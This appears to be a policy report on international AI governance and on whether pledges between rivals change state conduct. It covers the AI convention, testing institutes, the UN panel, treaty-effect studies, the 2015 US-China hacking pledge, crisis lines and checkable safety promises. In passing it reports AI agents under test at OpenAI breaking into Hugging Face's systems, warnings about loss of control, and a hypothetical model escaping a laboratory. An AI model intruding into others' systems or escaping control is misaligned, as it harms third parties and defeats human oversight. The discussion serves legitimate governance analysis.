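The AI convention is not in force after 27 months, but the delay alone is not a bad sign. The Vienna ozone convention was not in force after 27 months either, and the Montreal Protocol followed three months later. But both the United States and the Soviet Union had signed at Vienna, and governments had already scheduled talks on a protocol. No government is known to have started talks on a protocol to the AI convention that would cover the most advanced models.

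The convention also exempts national security activities and does not cover national defence, so it leaves out most of what the United States and China fear from each other. Each party may choose how to deal with private companies. According to declarations in the Overheid.nl register, Norway will apply the convention's own obligations to companies, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act. The convention could still become a useful human rights treaty, but a protocol on AI safety between rivals would need a different membership.

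### From Bletchley to a network of testing institutes

The Bletchley summit produced more institutions than its vague declaration required. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute there in November 2023, and Japan set one up three months later. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU said they intended to link such bodies, and the network launched that November. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

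This looks like what happened after Helsinki, where a series of meetings gave a loose pledge permanent institutions. But Britain had announced in April 2023, seven months before the Bletchley summit, the taskforce that became its institute, so the summit may have helped more with the other institutes than with the first.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. They finished their first guidance on best practice in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI. The guidance, for outside organisations that test AI models, covers how to choose a test, make results from different testers comparable and draw out a model's best performance, and what records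 to keep.

The work is technical and more precise than anything in the summit declarations. If two institutes test the same model with different settings, one may find a dangerous ability that the other misses, and a treaty limit on that ability would be useless. The Basel committee had to solve a similar problem before its 8 percent capital requirement was meaningful, because banks in different countries counted capital differently.

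All the largest banking centres had a seat on the Basel committee, but the network does not include China, which has the second-largest AI industry. The Basel supervisors could also order a bank to raise more capital, whereas the British and American institutes cannot order a company to hand over a model, let alone delay its release.

The United States confirmed in an executive order of June 2026 that its arrangements are voluntary. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain advanced models before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. They add that the order does not specify any testing during that time, and that its connection with the American institute's own testing agreements is unclear.

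Domestic law has moved faster elsewhere. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). But the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the summits, so the Act is not an example of a summit pledge becoming law. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is a better candidate. It requires large developers to report serious incidents and to publish their safety frameworks, which 16 companies had promised to do at the Seoul summit in 2024. According to Tanner and colleagues, California and New York have also coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, which Washington and Beijing have not yet done.

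Something similar may be happening in China. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants noted that Chinese law now includes risk categories from international AI safety reports, such as misuse and malfunction. Shared categories can spread through expert reports without any pledge between governments. They could make a later agreement easier to write, but they don't commit China to the same rules as other countries.

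### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The clearest example so far of a vague pledge becoming firmer is the promise in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly set up both eleven months later. People had been suggesting permanent AI bodies for years, and Natorski cites a survey of 47 proposals for global institutions, but few governments had acted on them.

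The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research and write an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments and other interested groups. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI. The panel would score only 1 for delegation because it cannot check whether states keep their promises.

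The United States let this resolution pass without a vote in August 2025. At the same meeting, however, it demanded a vote on UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

By February 2026 the American position had hardened. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, the United States insisted on a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, with two abstentions. Only Paraguay voted with it. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Newsday reported that China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in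 favour. China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue".

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report describes a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to act but may act too late if they wait for it to become clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

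The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The United States sent a White House adviser. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

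The Geneva meeting produced no negotiated text. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary that identifies four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as the promise and wider effects of AI, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need to cooperate. Almost no government would object to these, and none is a commitment, because the summary is the co-chairs' own.

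A scientific panel can still prepare the way for a treaty. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, it published its first report in 1990, and they signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992. Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies can lead to collective action if they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The climate panel gets some of its legitimacy from an awkward procedure in which governments approve its report summaries line by line. The AI panel is freer to write what it thinks, but governments can more easily disown findings they dislike.

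### Which conditions hold for AI

The successful pledges shared other features besides a dramatic event. The table compares them with the cyber norms and AI commitments. For Basel, the time runs from the committee's accord to the first national rules.

| Case | Time to a firm rule | Next step already arranged? | Main powers inside? | Could others see a breach? | Was staying out costly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
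| Ozone | 2½ years | Yes, talks on a protocol | Yes | Mostly, from production and trade | Yes, in lost trade |
| Human rights | 18 years | Yes, a draft covenant | Yes, though divided | Often, but governments denied it | Not very |
| Helsinki | 11 years | Yes, a follow-up meeting | Yes | Yes, once inspections began | Unclear, since almost all of Europe joined |
| Basel | Under 2 years | Yes, a deadline of 1992 | Yes | Yes, in banks' accounts | Yes, in access to New York and London |
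| Cyber norms | None after 11 years | Only more expert talks | Yes | Seldom with certainty | No |
| AI texts that both rivals joined | None after 3 years | Only more meetings | Yes | Seldom, because the texts are so vague | No |

These four cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they can't prove that these conditions cause pledges to harden. But they cast doubt on the view that AI pledges are first steps toward binding commitments that will follow within a few years. Only ozone and Basel moved that fast, and in both cases conduct was visible and staying out carried a penalty. The human rights covenants largely lacked both conditions. They took the longest, and governments that ratified them have often ignored them.

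AI has events that could move governments. Mythos helped to restart the talks between the United States and China in 2026. AI agents being tested at OpenAI also broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Afterwards, in September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping one such incident did not guarantee control over more capable systems. Unlike the Ukrainian blackout, these events exposed a danger that no government had deliberately created.

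Membership is a bigger obstacle. The United States and China both take part where the texts are vaguest. China is not in the Council of Europe's convention or the testing network, which do the more detailed work, and the United States is not in WAICO and opposes the UN panel. Governments have so far lost little by staying out of any of these bodies. The EU can make access to its market depend on its rules for AI models, as New York and London did with their rules for banks, but a government can let its companies meet the EU's rules in Europe without adopting them at home.

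The UN's second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The UN General Assembly has not committed to continuing the Dialogue after that. It will review the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027 and may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

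## Whether declarations change what states do

A pledge that never becomes binding can still matter if governments act on it, but selection effects make it hard to tell whether they do. If signatories behave better than other states, the difference may have existed before anyone signed. Downs and colleagues raised this problem against the managerial school.

### What a promise to the IMF achieved

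One of the best-known disputes about the selection effect concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its members can accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which commits them not to restrict ordinary payments to foreigners, such as those for imports. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) examined yearly records for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Governments that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 percent of their yearly records, compared with 76 percent for those that had not.

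The treaty can't have caused the whole difference of 50 percentage points, because countries with steadier economies have less need for restrictions. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons had tried to remove such influences by allowing for growth, currency reserves, swings in trade prices and the time since a country last had restrictions. Accepting the article still appeared to make a government up to 27 points less likely to restrict payments. Her explanation was that a government loses more credibility with investors by breaking a treaty promise than by merely changing its policy.

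Von Stein suspected that something nobody could measure directly, such as a growing belief in open markets, led governments to lift their restrictions and also made them more willing to sign. The timing supported her suspicion, since among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, starting about four years before they signed. The IMF contributed to this pattern by urging countries to lift restrictions before signing.

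Her statistical model has one equation for the decision to sign, one for the conduct of signatories and one for the conduct of non-signatories. It also allows for hidden influences that affect both signing and conduct, and she found that those that made countries more likely to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. She then used the model to predict how signing would have changed the conduct of an average non-signatory. It would have made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after the country had lifted them, but the effect almost disappeared by the second year.

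Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepting that signatories differ from other states but denying that this makes the treaty useless. A treaty can attract governments that intend to comply and then make it harder for them to change their minds. Reforms before signing may even be an effect of the treaty, if a government makes them in order to sign. Von Stein had anticipated this last point. She noted that restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing, which is odd for governments trying to build a reputation.

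When Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model without the correction for hidden influences, the estimated effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points in the first year and from 12.9 to 16.4 in the second. Most of the gap between the two original estimates therefore came from other modelling choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins also found that one variable in von Stein's model marked the years after signing. It perfectly predicted that a country had signed, which makes the method's estimates unreliable.

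They preferred to compare each of 66 signatories with a similar country that did not sign, one that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years, had a similar economy and was about as open to foreign capital. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1. But they found matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66. The unmatched signatories may well have been the countries most certain to sign, where selection is the greatest worry. Matching also can't correct for unmeasured differences.

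After thirty years of data on a binding rule with a clear test of compliance, careful researchers could still disagree about whether its lasting effect was close to nothing or close to a quarter. AI declarations have no comparable records. Endorsing one is also weaker evidence that a government is serious. The IMF usually had countries wait to accept Article VIII until they had lifted most of their restrictions, so acceptance was informative even if it changed nothing. A government could endorse the New Delhi Declaration without having done anything beforehand.

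### What reviews of treaties have found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much broader review in the journal *PNAS*, under the title *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail for the researchers to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

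*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, describes a review of treaties in six fields. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Some may have done harm. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

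Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement meant that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference. None of the six AI texts that the United States and China share provides for a penalty. If the finding applies to declarations as well as treaties, it supports the view of Downs and colleagues that demanding promises need the threat of penalties, and gives little support to the hope that reporting and peer review will be enough.

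The review has several weaknesses, starting with how it combined results. The studies measured outcomes as different as tariffs and children's health, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). If two treaties each reduce violations by 10 percentage points, but the standard error is 2 points for one and 8 points for the other, their Z-statistics are 5 and 1.25. Only the first passes 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A finding of "no measurable effect" can therefore mean that the treaty failed or that the data were poor, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties lack rigorous studies.

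Selection also affects the studies the review relies on. Governments often negotiate treaties where a problem is already serious, which can make the treaty look harmful. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so almost no countries remain outside it for comparison. The result on enforcement has a similar problem, because states that let a court punish them may be the ones that expected to comply anyway.

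Even the exception for trade is less certain than it looks. *Does the WTO promote trade?*, by Campos, Larch and colleagues, collects 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and its predecessor. The estimates vary widely in size, and some show membership increasing trade while others show it reducing trade. In security, the field closest to military AI, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with varying results. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and all built nuclear weapons, but they may have stayed out because they wanted the option of building them, which would make it hard to isolate the treaty's own effect.

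Studies that measured a treaty's effect at signing found larger effects than those that measured it at ratification or when the treaty came into force. Poirier suggests that the negotiations themselves may change behaviour, because they bring officials together and attract public attention. A declaration could have the same benefit without legal force. But the IMF dispute suggests another explanation. If governments tend to sign soon after they have reformed, the effect measured at signing will include the results of reforms that had other causes.

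The review also included only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out most of the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which are among the most relevant for rivals. Smaller groups did better (Poirier mentions fewer than five countries), so it would be a mistake to apply the review's gloomy conclusion directly to promises between Washington and Beijing.

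### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for an AI promise between the United States and China is the pledge Obama and Xi announced in Washington on 25 September 2015. They said neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property through computer networks to give its own companies a commercial advantage. Like the later AI promises, the pledge had no treaty behind it. But it named a specific act, and private security companies were already counting instances of it.

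The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. Earlier that year, American officials had discovered that hackers had stolen the personal records of about 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office. They suspected China, but even if they were right, a repeat of the theft would not have broken the pledge. Whether a theft broke the pledge also depended on intent. A stolen design for a jet engine could help an air force or an aircraft manufacturer, so investigators would have to find out who received it.

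In June 2016 the security company FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, a study of 72 hacker groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. For each month since early 2013, FireEye counted the networks that these groups had penetrated and were still active in. The count fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. In all, FireEye identified 262 compromised networks, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

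FireEye dated the start of the overall decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the fall between the months before the summit and the months after it does not by itself show that the pledge succeeded. The pledge should get credit only for any fall beyond what the earlier trend would have produced, and the size of that extra fall depends on how one projects the trend.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that hackers were active in 50 networks in June 2014, in 20 when the leaders made the pledge 15 months later, and in 8 after another eight months. Before the pledge, the count fell by an average of 2 a month. At that rate it would have reached 4 by the end, so the pledge seems to have achieved nothing. But a steady percentage decline fits the first two counts equally well, and it may be the better assumption because a count can't fall by 2 a month for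 long without going below zero. On that assumption the count would have fallen only to about 12, so the pledge seems to have lowered it by about four.

American pressure may explain both the decline and the pledge. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions against people and companies that profited from such hacking, and at the end of August the press reported that his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Meng Jianzhu, a senior Chinese security official, travelled to Washington in September to negotiate before Xi arrived. If fear of sanctions reduced the hacking, the threat mattered more than the pledge. The pledge may still have helped by making clear which conduct would bring sanctions and by giving Xi a way to stop without admitting anything.

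FireEye also pointed to changes inside China. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, and he had good reason to stop officers from hacking companies for private profit. These reforms would probably have reduced some theft even without American pressure.

The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the intrusions that it or its partners found, and much of the work appears to have moved from military units to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and its contractors, who were often more careful. Fewer but better intrusions could do as much damage. In a later campaign, for example, hackers broke into companies that managed other firms' computer systems, which gave them a route to many victims at once.

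Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into the networks of seven American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the announcement. This did not prove that the pledge had failed, since governments can take weeks to pass on new orders. In February 2016 the US director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told Congress that China was still spying successfully on American companies, but that private experts had not verified that the state was behind the recent activity or that anyone had used the stolen data for commercial gain.

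American accusations later became firmer. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still stealing commercial secrets through computer networks. That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement, although he said attacks had dropped dramatically after 2015. In December the Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies around the world in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and senior American officials said the campaign violated the 2015 pledge. China denied the accusations.

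The two governments were by then in a trade war, which gave American officials a reason to publicise Chinese theft and China less reason to restrain it. The breach therefore doesn't show that the pledge was empty from the start. Joyce was an official with little motive to flatter China, so his account is fairly good evidence that its conduct improved for two or three years, though much weaker evidence that the pledge caused the improvement.

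FireEye's data offer a partial check, because the company reported a decline across the United States and the 25 other countries together. The decline began in 2014, before any country had such a pledge from China, so something else must have started it. The comparison is weaker after 2015, because Britain obtained a similar promise in October of that year and the G20 leaders endorsed the same principle in November. Several countries that might have served as a comparison group therefore soon had a version of the pledge.

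The precedent suggests that promises about AI work better when they cover a specific act that outsiders can count. It also suggests that a change in conduct may last only as long as the wider relationship supports it. The voluntary UN cyber norms of the same year were not backed by a specific threat, and there was no agreed way to count breaches.

### How crisis lines have performed

A crisis line requires different conduct, because someone has to answer when relations are at their worst. The United States and China agreed to a direct line between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. In several crises, Chinese officials chose not to talk or took a long time to get permission; the lines themselves have seldom been the problem. Some of the attempts in the table went through embassies or ordinary official channels, but they faced the same political obstacle.

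| Date | Event | What happened to the contact |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton until 14 May, a week later |
| April 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan | American officials could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours |
| October 2020 and January 2021 | American generals learned that China feared an attack | The two countries' top military officers spoke both times |
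| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | China cancelled several military talks and reportedly did not return calls from the Pentagon |
| February 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin |

After the 2001 collision, the US deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, said it could be hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone when very difficult issues arose. China's defence ministry gave a reason in 2023, saying that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. The Pentagon complained that year that China had refused or ignored more than a dozen requests for talks between senior officials since 2021. Military contacts resumed after the Woodside summit, and the two countries' top officers spoke by video on 21 December 2023.

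Chinese officials have reasons besides irritation for not answering crisis lines. An officer who picks up the phone may have no authority to say anything until party leaders have agreed on a position. China has also used military contacts as leverage, cutting them off to show displeasure over Taiwan. And Chinese analysts have argued that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, whereas Beijing would prefer them to stay away.

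This list makes crisis lines look worse than they are, because routine calls are reported less often than ignored ones. In calls in 2020 and 2021, General Mark Milley, the top American officer, assured his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, that the United States was stable and was not about to attack. The calls became public only months later, through a book by two American journalists. Nobody can know whether a misunderstanding would have led to war without them, but crisis lines are meant to provide this sort of reassurance.

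The United States and the Soviet Union did better with the hotline they set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They first used it in earnest during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when their leaders exchanged about 20 messages in six days, partly to explain the movements of their navies. The line carried written text, which gave each side time to translate and consult before replying. Written messages would probably suit Chinese decision-making better than a sudden phone call.

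The channel for AI incidents announced in September 2026 would face the same difficulty. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. The record supports this, since officials are more likely to answer a caller they have already dealt with on smaller matters.

Some AI incidents might be easier to discuss. In 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023, China was angry about something the United States had done. An accident that threatened both countries or an attack by terrorists would be different. Jiang spoke to President George W. Bush by telephone the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, only five months after the collision near Hainan. A model that escaped from a laboratory and damaged systems in both countries might bring a similar response, at least if neither government believed the other had released it deliberately.

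### What anyone has measured for AI

There is much less evidence about AI pledges, and the most systematic scores don't measure their effect. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto grades how far G7 members keep the promises they make at summits, including some on AI. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. The group averages the scores and converts the result to a percentage, so an average of 0 becomes 50 percent.

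Converting the average score to a percentage can make a mixed record look good. If five of the eight participants, counting the European Union, fully comply with an AI promise, two make some progress and one does nothing, their average is 0.5. That becomes 75 percent, although three of the eight fell short. Across all subjects, G7 commitments typically score around 75 percent.

A high score may mean only that the promise was easy to keep. A government that promises to "advance" a discussion of AI can comply by attending a meeting that was already scheduled. The scores still show which promises governments neglect, but they can't be used to compare the main rivals, because neither China nor Russia belongs to the G7. A related group in Toronto grades G20 members, including the United States, China and Russia, in much the same way. No one is known to have graded the United States and China on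 the six texts they share.

The most detailed scores are for companies, not states. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues examined 16 companies that made eight commitments to the Biden administration, starting in July 2023. The commitments covered testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the files that contain what a model has learned. The researchers broke each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company met them.

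OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But the researchers could give credit only for what companies had disclosed. A company that protected its weights well but kept its methods secret would get the same score as one that left its weights exposed. The study therefore measures public accountability better than security. It also doesn't compare the companies' conduct with their conduct before the pledge, or with that of companies that never made it.

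Company scores are only indirect evidence of whether states keep their promises to each other. The Bletchley Declaration left most safety testing to developers, so a government that signs it depends partly on its companies to carry it out. But companies also answer to customers and investors, and the White House was watching them, whereas no one has comparable authority over a great power. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made their own safety commitments through an industry alliance. If researchers applied the same criteria to them and to the companies already scored, they could at least find out whether the rivals' industries follow similar practices.

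A declaration can get credit for a change that began before it. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development in September 2026, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also scaled back his company's work. Both did so before Trump and Xi met in Washington. If American development was slower in the winter than in the summer, someone could credit the summit, although the companies had announced the change beforehand. Fear of an AI catastrophe may have moved both the companies and the presidents.

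### What a sound test would need

A sound test of a declaration's effect needs a stated action, a baseline, a comparison group and a date. The action must be something a government could fail to do, such as testing, by the end of 2028, half of all new advanced models before release.

The baseline should begin well before the signing, and preferably before the negotiations. In the IMF data, conduct changed about four years before governments signed, so a study that started only one year before would have counted much of the reform as normal behaviour and had too few years of data to show a trend. A baseline of several years is hard to obtain for AI because most government testing bodies date only from late 2023 or later.

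A comparison group shows what else was changing at the time. Suppose the signatories of the testing promise raise the share of new models they test from 20 percent to 60 percent, while similar countries that did not sign go from 15 percent to 45 percent. The signatories improved by 40 points and the others by 30, so the estimated effect of the promise is 10 points. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have improved by the same amount without the promise. If the signatories were already improving faster, the estimate is too high, and if the other countries copied them, it is too low.

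When an action has a known date, researchers can check whether a trend changed after it. *Quasi-experimental* studies, which imitate an experiment without random assignment, often rely on such a date. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* treats the 2003 decision to adopt the tobacco treaty as an intervention applied to the whole world. It tests whether the trend in cigarette consumption changed after that date, and compares actual consumption with a forecast based on earlier years. It found no significant change in the rate at which world consumption was already falling. This finding does not show whether tobacco taxes or smoking bans work. Similarly, AI safety tests could work well even if a declaration did nothing to spread them.

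Few existing promises come close to meeting these conditions.

| Promise | Stated action | Baseline | Possible comparison | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China pledge on commercial hacking, 2015 | Yes, though it depends on intent | Private counts from 2013 | Hacking for military or political purposes | In effect at once |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Partly | Secret | None that outsiders can see | None |
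| British–American testing memorandum, 2024 | Yes, at least one joint test | No earlier joint tests by the two institutes | Pairs of institutes without a memorandum | No deadline |
| US–China channel for AI incidents, 2026 | No stated duty to call | No known record of earlier warnings about AI | Existing military lines | Only for the next meeting |

A promise between the United States and China has no natural comparison group, because no other pair of rivals resembles them. Researchers can instead compare conduct that the promise covers with similar conduct that it leaves out. For the 2015 pledge, they would compare commercial theft with spying on governments. If both fell equally, the cause was probably something general, such as Xi's military reforms. If only commercial theft fell, the pledge or the threat of sanctions would be a more likely cause. If the two states promised to test AI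 models for their ability to help with biological weapons, researchers could compare that testing with testing for a danger the promise did not mention.

Governments could make such tests much easier, at little expense, if they published figures for the previous few years when they announced a promise and named the measure they expected to be judged by. A government that only wanted credit for what it was already doing would have a reason to refuse, because others could see from the figures that it had changed nothing.

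## Which safety commitments rivals could keep and check

A safety promise between rivals has a fair chance of lasting if each side would keep it for its own reasons, or if each would find out quickly when the other broke it. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vance said he did not know, because China might not do the same. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which quotes him, proposes a device that both countries could trust to record the traffic of an AI data centre. Better checks might change his answer, but a government that accepts them must let its rival see something it would rather hide.

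### What both countries already worry about

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, most from 2023 and early 2024. They read regulations, technical standards and company papers but left out international declarations, so their results are separate from the evidence in the six shared texts. Bilingual researchers picked out 430 passages and labelled each with the risk or kind of rule it discussed. Two of them then graded how closely the two countries agreed on each subject.

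| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; users who cannot find out how a system works | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; failure in unusual conditions; decisions nobody can explain | Testing models, including by simulated attack; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
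| Weak | Privacy | Controls on data and computing power; risk assessments; disclosure; liability; pilot schemes |

The countries agree most about ordinary product quality. Controls on computing power are among the topics they agree on least. This hurts the prospects for any limit on training, because most schemes for checking such a limit start by controlling the chips.

A moderate grade can also hide a large difference. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested whether models gave out information on hazardous chemicals, but at first it classed such information as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. In his 2023 executive order, President Biden asked how much AI would add to someone's ability to build a weapon. A model that refuses every question about poisons would pass the Chinese test, but it might fail the American one by helping with a series of harmless-looking steps.

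The study describes conditions in spring 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and many of those came from Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. The study also did not measure how often two readers would label the same passage differently. Its finding that both countries worry about theft of model weights is probably less out of date, since a model like Mythos is a more tempting target than any model in 2024.

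Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test models for dangers to national security and how to keep non-state groups from getting the models. They would leave reliability to technical standards bodies, where companies that sell in both countries have a reason to agree.

### What cooperation could give away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered what a government might lose by working with a rival. They used past cases and technical research to assess four risks in each of four fields, but ran no experiments. They ranked the fields by risk alone, without weighing the benefits of cooperation.

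One risk is that joint safety work makes AI more capable everywhere. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful. Joint work may also help the weaker side catch up. It may expose secrets, because two countries that study how AI could attack a power grid have to discuss how their grids work. A partner may also use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

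Bucknall and colleagues judged that research on verification and shared protocols was safer than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. A verification tool mostly confirms what a country has claimed. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, states could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The main danger is a hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance, so the researchers suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides know.

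Shared computers are riskier because a partner could use them to train something else. Evaluations are risky because the methods testers use to draw out a model's best performance can also improve the model itself. For example, telling early language models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

Governments could agree on which dangers to test for, how to report results and what score should stop a release, while each kept its own questions and techniques. This could reconcile the two studies, which share an author but seem to disagree about evaluations. Siddiqui and colleagues want governments to discuss tests for the most dangerous abilities, which Bucknall and colleagues consider the most sensitive part of the field. Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares baseline tests for AI with crash tests for cars. The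 comparison is useful but limited, because a regulator can safely publish the speed and barrier used in a crash test, whereas a published test for help with biological weapons would show terrorists what they need to learn.

In the early 1960s the United States set a good precedent for sharing safety measures with a rival when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

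### Which promises look most practical

| Promise | Benefit if both keep it | What a rival might learn | How easily others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of serious incidents | Moderate, but high in a crisis | Little, if messages stick to technical facts | Easy for test calls, hard for a government that stays silent |
| Use common methods for testing models | Moderate | Little about reporting rules, a lot about ways to draw out dangerous abilities | Easy on a model anyone can download |
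| Protect model weights from thieves | High | A lot, if outsiders inspect the defences | Hard until a stolen model turns up |
| Publish no weights of a model that fails an agreed test | High | Little | Easy, but only after publication |
| Delay wide deployment until a model passes tests | High | Some, if outsiders see the results | Easy for public services, hard for use inside a laboratory or army |
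| Train no model above a set size | Possibly the highest | A lot | Feasible for large known sites, hard for small hidden ones |

The benefits in the table are rough judgements that depend on which danger people consider worst. People who mainly fear criminals will rate protection against theft highest, while those who fear losing control of a model during training will want the last promise in the table, because the harm may happen before a developer is ready to deploy the model.

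Each government would want to protect its secret models from theft whatever its rival did, so a promise to do so needs little enforcement. But that promise doesn't cover models that developers release publicly. Anyone can see such a release and test the model, but by then it is too late to withdraw it. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, told a conference in Doha on 5 December 2026 that released models "cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). A useful promise would therefore require a test before release, with a record that the other government could examine if the model later proved dangerous.

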